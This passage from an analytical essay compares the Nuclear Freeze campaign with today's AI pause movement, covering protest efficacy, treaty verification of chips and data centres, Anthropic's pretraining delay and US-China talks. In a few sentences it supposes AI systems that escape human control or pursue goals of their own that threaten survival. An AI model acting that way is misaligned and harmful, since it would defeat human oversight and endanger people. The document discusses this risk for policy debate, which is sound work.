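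The other cases ought to worry PauseAI. Harrison credits protesters with 30 to 60 points for the cancellation of a Harvard geoengineering experiment and 30 to 50 for Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops, but only 1 to 10 for the tightening of international rules on CFCs. That last range is the lowest in the study, and it is for the Montreal Protocol, the precedent PauseAI puts first. Protesters seem to have done best against a single project or the policy of one country or region, whereas PauseAI wants a treaty that binds rival powers. Harrison's companion study, *Go Mobilize Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI*, examines whether protests could bring about a unilateral American pause within five years, a goal closer to the successful cases.

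One commenter objected that none of these movements had faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that policymakers had not seen any of the technologies as uniquely important to national competitiveness. The commenter thought AI was more like the railways, and that activists could easily learn the wrong lessons from nuclear power or genetically modified crops. Harrison replied that actual spending on AI lobbying was no higher than the biotechnology industry's had been, and that Reagan's own advisers had resisted arms control on grounds of national security. Harrison is more convincing about competitiveness, at least for the Freeze, since no technology mattered more to the superpowers than nuclear weapons. The point about money is harder to answer, because companies' lobbying budgets in 2023 are a poor guide to what they would spend to prevent a ban on their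 main product.

Harrison wrote in the discussion under *Efficacy of AI Activism* that a pause had few allies among political elites, so for now protest was more likely to raise public awareness than to win a pause.

### The argument over protest

Harrison was writing for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. They and the rationalists, an overlapping online community, disagree about whether AI safety should have a protest movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* says that AI safety advocates have historically worked behind the scenes, persuading officials and companies directly (the "inside game") rather than mobilising the public (the "outside game").

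The best argument for public campaigning is that politicians have little incentive to act without public pressure. Da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, believes it and then does nothing, because no constituent has ever mentioned the subject to her. They say Saskia Bricmont, a real member, agreed with them in February 2026 but asked for more public support. This is an anecdote from a group that was appealing for money, but the Freeze supports the same point. McFarlane would hardly have needed an arms control policy to get funding for the MX missile if voters had been indifferent.

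A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, was less sure. The US administration's recent "Fable ban", aimed at one of Anthropic's models, had happened without visible public pressure, and the commenter suspected that people with contacts in the White House had much more leverage than a movement. Fournes replied that when one administration acts overnight without a constituency behind it, another can reverse the decision just as quickly. Reagan's zero option lasted for a similar reason, since he had spent years defending it to a worried public.

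Some critics think a movement would do harm. One commenter relayed an argument from a private discussion that companies or politicians would capture a large, loosely informed movement and use it for their own purposes, perhaps leaving the AI companies more entrenched or China alone in the lead. In this view, quiet diplomacy would be harder to capture. Another commenter replied that any attempt at regulation carries the same risk, and that the critics had not shown the result would be worse than unregulated competition. Da Rui and Fournes believe that a precise demand protects a movement from capture. But the Freeze had a fairly precise demand, and Reagan still borrowed its language to promote missile defence, so a precise demand isn't much protection against a skilled politician.

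The fear of violence has some basis. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by a senior member of Stop AI, a more confrontational group. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes two activists who met through PauseAI and bonded over their interest in civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI forbids. Civil resistance is far from violence, but the story shows that PauseAI has limited control over its members, because they can leave rather than follow its rules. Da Rui and Fournes think an association with violence could be "catastrophic" for the movement, and they promise to disown any group that advocates violence.

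Relations between the two camps can also become strained. One commenter complained that Elmore's personal attacks on people who deal with AI companies made it hard to work with PauseAI US. Alvaro Cuba, the group's development director, defended her for confronting people who join the companies and telling them the work is morally wrong.

Campaigners also disagree about whether to join forces with people who care more about jobs, art or data centres than about extinction. Opposition to data centres was growing fast by the second quarter of 2025, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. PauseAI wants to draw on some of this opposition but rejects the label "anti-AI". It has run a campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", that starts with unemployment and moves on to catastrophe. The obvious risk is that people recruited this way never come to care about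 extinction. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI.

Such an alliance marched in London in February 2026. PauseAI organised the march with groups that campaign against the present harms of AI, and about 300 people walked past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Da Rui and Fournes call it the largest AI safety protest up to that time. In Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a speaker lists the marchers' different concerns, from safety to human dignity, and says that they have all reached the same conclusion, which is to slow down.

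Da Rui and Fournes say that people who had come because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at an assembly after the march. But a supporter who was there recalls that the people at each table listed their worries, nobody seemed to change their mind, and the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. The supporter was also troubled that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned the risk of extinction. The supporter's account is more believable because they were thinking of donating to PauseAI and had no reason to belittle the event.

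The Freeze shows that a broad alliance can work, but its members all asked for the same thing. Bishops and budget hawks had different reasons for wanting the arms race to stop, and a freeze would have satisfied both. In an anti-AI coalition, people who oppose a data centre may be content if the company builds it in another county, and workers may settle for compensation. Governments could satisfy much of the coalition with such concessions without slowing AI down.

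There is little direct evidence that AI protests have changed anything. PauseAI's best example is its letter of complaint to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which sixty British policymakers signed. News coverage of the letter established that the company had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A couple of months later, the institute got early access to the next major version. The timing suggests the campaign may have helped, but Google may have had other reasons.

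### "Freeze AI"

Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes the February march as part of a wave of demonstrations, some of them against OpenAI's work for the US military. By September the demand for a halt had support in Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Within days, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that companies must improve their models more slowly.

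In *Freeze AI!*, published in *The Nation* on 25 September, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) proposed the Freeze as the model for a response. He argues that Forsberg succeeded because she asked for something simple, ambitious and bilateral. She had noticed that most people avoid campaigns against single weapons, which involve technical arguments and one-sided concessions. Her proposal let ordinary voters into a debate that experts had dominated, and Reagan's belligerence drove them towards it. Lovely describes a coalition that included retired admirals and Hollywood celebrities, and he cites Maar's judgement that religious groups were its most important supporters.

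Lovely is right about how the Freeze grew, and his point about single weapons applies well to AI. A campaign against one dangerous model would be out of date within months, and few voters want to argue about how much computing power a law should permit. But the qualities that drew a million marchers to the Freeze did not secure a halt to the nuclear arms race.

The campaign group Irreplaceable went further than Lovely and called a national walkout for 20 October with eighteen partner organisations, including National Nurses United, Public Citizen and the climate group Sunrise Movement. In *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, Irreplaceable recalls that experts called a nuclear freeze naive and that a million people filled Central Park, after which "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink." It adds, "They walked out in 1982. Now it's our turn".

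This account gets the history wrong. The march of 12 June 1982 was on a Saturday, so it was not a walkout. Reagan had softened his rhetoric and proposed strategic arms talks before the march, and the INF Treaty came more than five years after it.

Irreplaceable's slogan is "Freeze AI Now", but its timetable is more gradual. In *Our Plan*, the group says it will build a base of supporters in 2026 and unite unions, parents, nurses and faith leaders behind a federal agenda in 2027. In 2028, an election year, it will press every politician to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown". It hopes that a new president and Congress will act within their first hundred days, and that binding rules will be law by 1 January 2030. These rules would protect workers and civil liberties and forbid the development of AI that endangers humanity.

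On 1 December, a day after Semafor reported on a new campaign to freeze AI development, the conservative writer Noah Rothman attacked the use of the Nuclear Freeze as a model. In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Rothman (2026) calls the campaigners dogmatic and repeats Krauthammer's description of the Freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". The charge of dogmatism does not fit PauseAI, whose leaders call a pause a means to an end and say they would support a better option if one appeared. Krauthammer's phrase was a poor description of the Freeze, and it is no better as a description of a halt to the AI companies' most important work. Rothman could have made more of the fact that the superpowers never adopted a freeze.

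### The two campaigns compared

AI safety protests are still far smaller than the anti-nuclear ones were. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance at the group's protests has doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, attendance would need just over eleven doublings to grow from the 300 people who marched in London to 750,000, the lower estimate for Central Park. That would take about six and a half years, until the autumn of 2032. It may take longer, because some of the London marchers came through PauseAI's allies, and PauseAI can't keep adding allies at the same rate for ever.

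However, movements seldom grow so evenly. The Freeze grew from a four-page paper to a rally in Central Park in 26 months, helped by Reagan's rhetoric and by churches and peace groups that already had members and meeting places. Da Rui and Fournes are counting on a similar surge, set off by a dramatic event, and argue that an organisation must already exist to make use of it. The Freeze's history supports that argument. But PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, and in the summer of 2026 it had only enough money to last until October.

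The AI coalition is broad but divided. Irreplaceable's partners are mostly progressive groups, and none is a church. Conservatives have their own organisation, Humans First, which published an "America First AI Policy" in October. The headline of Gold (2026), *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, indicates that its proposals are far from a mutual halt. The same month, a progressive group, Guardrails Action, warned politicians to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The left and the right both want stricter rules for AI in 2026 but are asking for different ones, whereas a Democrat and a Republican put their names to the same freeze resolution in 1982.

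Forsberg rightly insisted that a freeze had to be bilateral. The AI campaigners' demands differ most from hers on this point, which is also where she would have minded most. Irreplaceable uses her word "freeze", but its plan is for American law and mentions no agreement with China. PauseAI does not cite her, but its proposal is much closer to hers. Its *Theory of Change* gives the race between companies and countries as a reason why no pause exists yet, and concludes that the pause must be international. PauseAI has not been consistent, though. *The Feasibility of a Pause* suggests that a ban in the United States alone, or just in California, would be enough to start with. By 2026 da Rui and Fournes were promising never to ask for a unilateral pause, and they listed "West pauses, China wins" among the ways their movement could fail.

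PauseAI has national groups in more than fifteen countries, but its weakness is that it has none in China and leaves the United States to Elmore's organisation. One commenter guessed that a treaty was three times as likely to succeed if it began with American policymakers as with Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number. An Australian volunteer replied that countries outside the US–China rivalry can propose terms that neither power would have to treat as a surrender.

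If the AI campaigners' fears are right, time is a greater problem for them than it was for Forsberg. The Freeze took two years to get talks and waited more than seven for a treaty. Irreplaceable allows a little over three years from the walkout to a federal law, which would be quick by comparison. But the companies could keep building more capable systems throughout that period, and the plan depends on a president who has not yet been elected.

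### Trump and guardrails

President Trump changed his position on AI risk more than once in the autumn of 2026. *Will AI cause Doomsday?* (Thomas, 2026) reports that he and House Speaker Mike Johnson acknowledged on the weekend of 12 September that AI needed guardrails. By Monday, Trump was calling fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

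Trump's November remark came after the walkout, but it only took him back to roughly where he had been in mid-September, before the walkout. That weakens the case for crediting the protest. Thomas, a columnist who thinks the fears are overblown, presents the September concession as a response to warnings from AI insiders. Historians can trace some of Reagan's decisions to the Freeze because they have the memos in which his officials worried about it. Without similar evidence from Trump's White House, the insiders' warnings explain his change of tone at least as well as the protests do.

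## Whether nuclear arms control carries over to AI

The AI insiders who have been warning politicians also draw on nuclear history. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or even pause AI development, with the agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The company said all the leading laboratories would have to take part and have a credible way to show they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine.

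In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), the defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that nuclear comparisons mislead because AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, needs no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium, and gains strategic value gradually rather than with the first working device. They are criticizing non-proliferation, in which the states that control nuclear material keep it from everyone else. Forsberg wanted two countries that already had nuclear weapons to stop building more at the same time, and PauseAI wants a treaty under which the countries that lead in AI would do much the same. Some of Horowitz and Kahn's objections are much weaker against a mutual halt, but others are just as strong.

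### Companies, customers and rivals

Governments ordered and paid for nuclear weapons, so a government that signed a treaty could carry it out by giving orders. Private companies build the most advanced AI, so a government would have to restrain its own firms to comply with a treaty. That makes a treaty harder, but not unusually so. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, obliges its members to regulate private chemical plants.

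The difference is a bigger problem for protesters, because Congress pressured Reagan by withholding money for the MX missile but can't stop a privately funded company that way. Campaigners do gain some new allies, because AI companies depend on staff who are hard to replace. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of these companies signed that July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. The employees asked for the option to slow down, but not for a halt.

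AI's civilian value weakens the case for both protest and a treaty. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, as Horowitz and Kahn point out, and a freeze on warheads would not have taken away anything most Americans used. A halt to AI would deprive people of any benefits better systems might have brought, including medical treatments. Governments would also have more reason to cheat on a halt than on a warhead freeze, since a secret AI programme could make a country richer as well as stronger.

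To reduce this drawback, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous advances but leave people free to use current, safe AI. MIRI wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. The proposal is a sensible compromise, and it would make a halt easier to defend to voters, but it will not satisfy people who expect the next systems to be the valuable ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives AI's "great benefits" as one of his reasons for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

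AI campaigners also have less visible harm to point to. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* observes that Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed the horrors of nuclear war, while nothing similar has happened with the existential threats people attribute to AI. But it calls the idea that the shock of the bombings convinced leaders to stop proliferation "too simple". The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan within a year of Hiroshima, but the proposal failed.

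The Freeze is a closer precedent for AI than the test-ban campaigns because it warned of a war that had never happened, while test-ban campaigners could point to strontium in milk. In *Strange Stability*, a review of Benjamin Wilson's history of Cold War scientists, Matias (2026) relays a naval officer's argument that policymakers rely on experts' speculative forecasts when weapons are rarely used. Matias suspects that well-funded people who tell apocalyptic stories about AI may want the same influence and job security that Cold War experts enjoyed. That is a fair reason to ask who pays an expert, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

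Still, AI campaigners have to win an argument that Forsberg could skip. Many people doubt that an AI system could escape human control, whereas nobody in 1982 doubted that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city. The harm from AI might also come without any single shocking event. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, compares AI to nuclear winter, with its uncertain chain of disruptions, rather than to a sudden nuclear attack. These differences weaken the case for protest more than the case for a treaty, since governments can act on forecasts that don't move the public.

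The balance of power in AI is mainly an obstacle to a treaty. In the early 1980s the superpowers were roughly equal, and Forsberg could argue that both had more than enough weapons. In AI, American companies lead, though Amodei says they are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). A halt today would preserve that lead, and *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that many people in China therefore regard American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to stay ahead.

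A halt that leaves one side ahead is possible. The Soviet Union joined the 1958 test moratorium, which Eisenhower's advisers expected to preserve an American lead. The American lead in AI might even help campaigners at home, because voters in 1982 disliked a freeze that would leave the Soviet Union ahead. Horowitz and Kahn's point that AI's value grows gradually is more troubling. Even an old, crude bomb gives a country most of what it wants from nuclear weapons, so a government can stop there. With AI, every small improvement is worth having, so neither government has an obvious point at which it has enough.

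### How inspectors would check a halt

Cold War arms controllers could count large objects, such as missile silos, in satellite photographs, and aircraft collected debris from atmospheric tests. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear plants to make sure that nobody diverts material to weapons. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) calls the agency "extraordinarily successful" at this, except in Iraq in the late 1980s, though it opposes copying the model.

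Inspectors checking an AI halt would have to do something like this:

1. Agree on a limit, such as the total number of calculations that a developer may use to train one model.
2. Count the advanced chips, by comparing manufacturers' sales records with what buyers actually hold.
3. Find the data centres where those chips are running.
4. Establish what the chips are doing, because the same hardware can train a forbidden model or answer questions with a permitted one.
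5. Watch for research that makes training cheaper, since this would let developers build better models without exceeding the limit.

Chips are easier to count because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch manufacturer, ASML. Nvidia dominates chip design. Horowitz and Kahn accept this but answer that smugglers have already moved large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, and that Chinese firms will eventually learn to make their own.

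The second part of that answer is a strong objection to an export ban but a weaker one to a treaty. A ban has to work against a country that wants the chips, whereas under a treaty China would have agreed to inspections, and inspectors could visit Chinese chip factories as well as Taiwanese ones. But export controls may make inspection harder by encouraging China to build a separate supply chain. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy as it tried to develop its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was "probably many years behind". Amodei wants the United States to maintain export controls while it seeks co-operation with China on safety, but those two policies may conflict.

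Large data centres are also hard to hide, since they need big buildings, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. But an outside observer can't tell whether a busy data centre is training a new model or serving customers, an ambiguity like that of seismic signals in the 1950s. The owner may also not be the user. AsiaOne reports that the US Commerce Department moved in November to restrict Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese firms can rent computing power. A treaty would therefore need people or monitoring equipment inside the data centres, which would bring back the dispute over on-site inspections that prevented a complete test ban in 1963.

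A fixed limit on computing power also becomes looser as algorithms improve. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. After one year, a developer who stays exactly at the limit could train a model that would originally have needed three times the limit, and after two years, nine times. To keep capabilities where they were, the parties would have to cut the limit to a ninth within two years, for example from 90,000 chips to 10,000 for runs of the same length. A cluster of 10,000 chips is easier to hide, and many more organisations could afford one. Missiles posed no such problem, because a missile that inspectors could count in 1987 was still about as big in 1989.

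A halt would probably slow this progress, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Scher and colleagues would restrict dangerous research as well as the scale of training. This is the right response, but it would require inspectors to police what people work on, which is more intrusive than anything in the INF Treaty. RAND, an American research organisation, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and one theme of its comparison is that governing physical and non-physical assets presents different challenges. Chips are physical assets, as missiles are, but an algorithm is more like an encryption method, which anybody can copy once it is public.

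Another AI Frontiers article, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, proposes a simpler method. The United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies, without waiting for futuristic technology to make a deal cheat-proof. Anthropic has made a modest start on this in the United States, where it has begun working with independent evaluators who have roughly the same access as an employee. Such auditors could see a company's training runs and research but not a secret government project, so somebody would still have to look for undeclared data centres. Getting Chinese auditors into American laboratories would also be extremely hard while American officials worry about China stealing AI secrets.

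The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* say that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI deliberately. Their disagreement with the proposal's supporters may be partly about how strict verification must be. A treaty can work without making cheating impossible, as long as it exposes cheating before the cheat gains a decisive advantage. When the INF Treaty was signed in 1987, a few hidden missiles would have made little difference to the nuclear balance. But if the American lead in AI is less than a year, a secret programme that went undetected for a year could erase it, so an AI treaty would need faster and more thorough checks than the INF Treaty did.

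Campaigners can reasonably reply that a government has less reason to cheat if the forbidden system might escape its control. Unlike a secret bomb, an uncontrollable AI would threaten the country that built it as well as other countries. This makes an AI treaty more attractive than a nuclear one, but only to governments that believe in the danger. A leader who thinks his own scientists can control the system will see an advantage in building it, and will suspect his rival of thinking the same.

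The concepts behind nuclear arms control look more useful for AI than its inspection methods, which will need a lot of new work. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, argues that concepts are worth borrowing, including the norms that made nuclear weapons taboo. RAND also stresses norms. This seems reasonable, since the idea that rivals can limit a technology without trusting each other is not specific to nuclear weapons.

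### Anthropic's six-week delay

One company can slow down without a treaty. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted the time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

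The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates from its model that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although its forecasters think this is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

That is partly because Anthropic postponed one training run but carried on with its research. The result therefore depends as much on the kind of pause as on Anthropic acting alone. Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that even the 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly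 worse. They used the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so their figure does not independently support Lifland's. But the model would have to be wrong by a very large factor for a six-week delay at one company to provide the years that Lifland thinks safety research needs.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had drawn the same conclusion about earlier temporary slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) in September that "we need predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". This is hard to achieve voluntarily because a company that stops for longer gives its rivals time to overtake it.

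One side's restraint can still be a useful signal, as it was when Khrushchev and Kennedy halted tests before the talks of 1958 and 1963. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. If that is right, the United States would lose less of its lead than it would if Chinese progress were unaffected. But Khrushchev and Kennedy spoke for their governments. The Chinese leadership can learn very little from a company's delay about what Washington will do, particularly when the company's chief executive opposes a pause.

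### What Washington and Beijing say about a halt

Neither the American nor the Chinese government wants an agreement to limit AI. On 14 September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". But Chinese officials do take some of the risks seriously. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that the minister of state security had just published an essay on six dangers of AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime.

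When Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Bessent said in November that the two sides would exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. Neither side committed to slowing development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The nearest nuclear equivalent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which made accidents less dangerous but did not limit either side's weapons.

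The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official account in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump's opposition to robust regulation extended to global rules. The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Bessent said in an interview that both accepted the need for human involvement in major military decisions. This rule covers how armies use AI and would not stop either country from building more capable systems. Bessent insisted in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

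Chinese officials seem to be changing how they discuss the danger. That week *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival. The analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese publication (quoted in jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Campaigners need this belief to spread for their argument about shared danger to work. But *Qiushi* did not call for a slowdown, and in Hong Kong on 2 December Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

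Such refusals do not always last. Khrushchev was still rejecting a limited test ban a few weeks before he accepted one. By then, though, his government had spent years negotiating over a ban, and his successors later endorsed a nuclear freeze. The Chinese government has not even accepted an AI halt as a goal, and protesters in London or Washington have no obvious way to change its mind.
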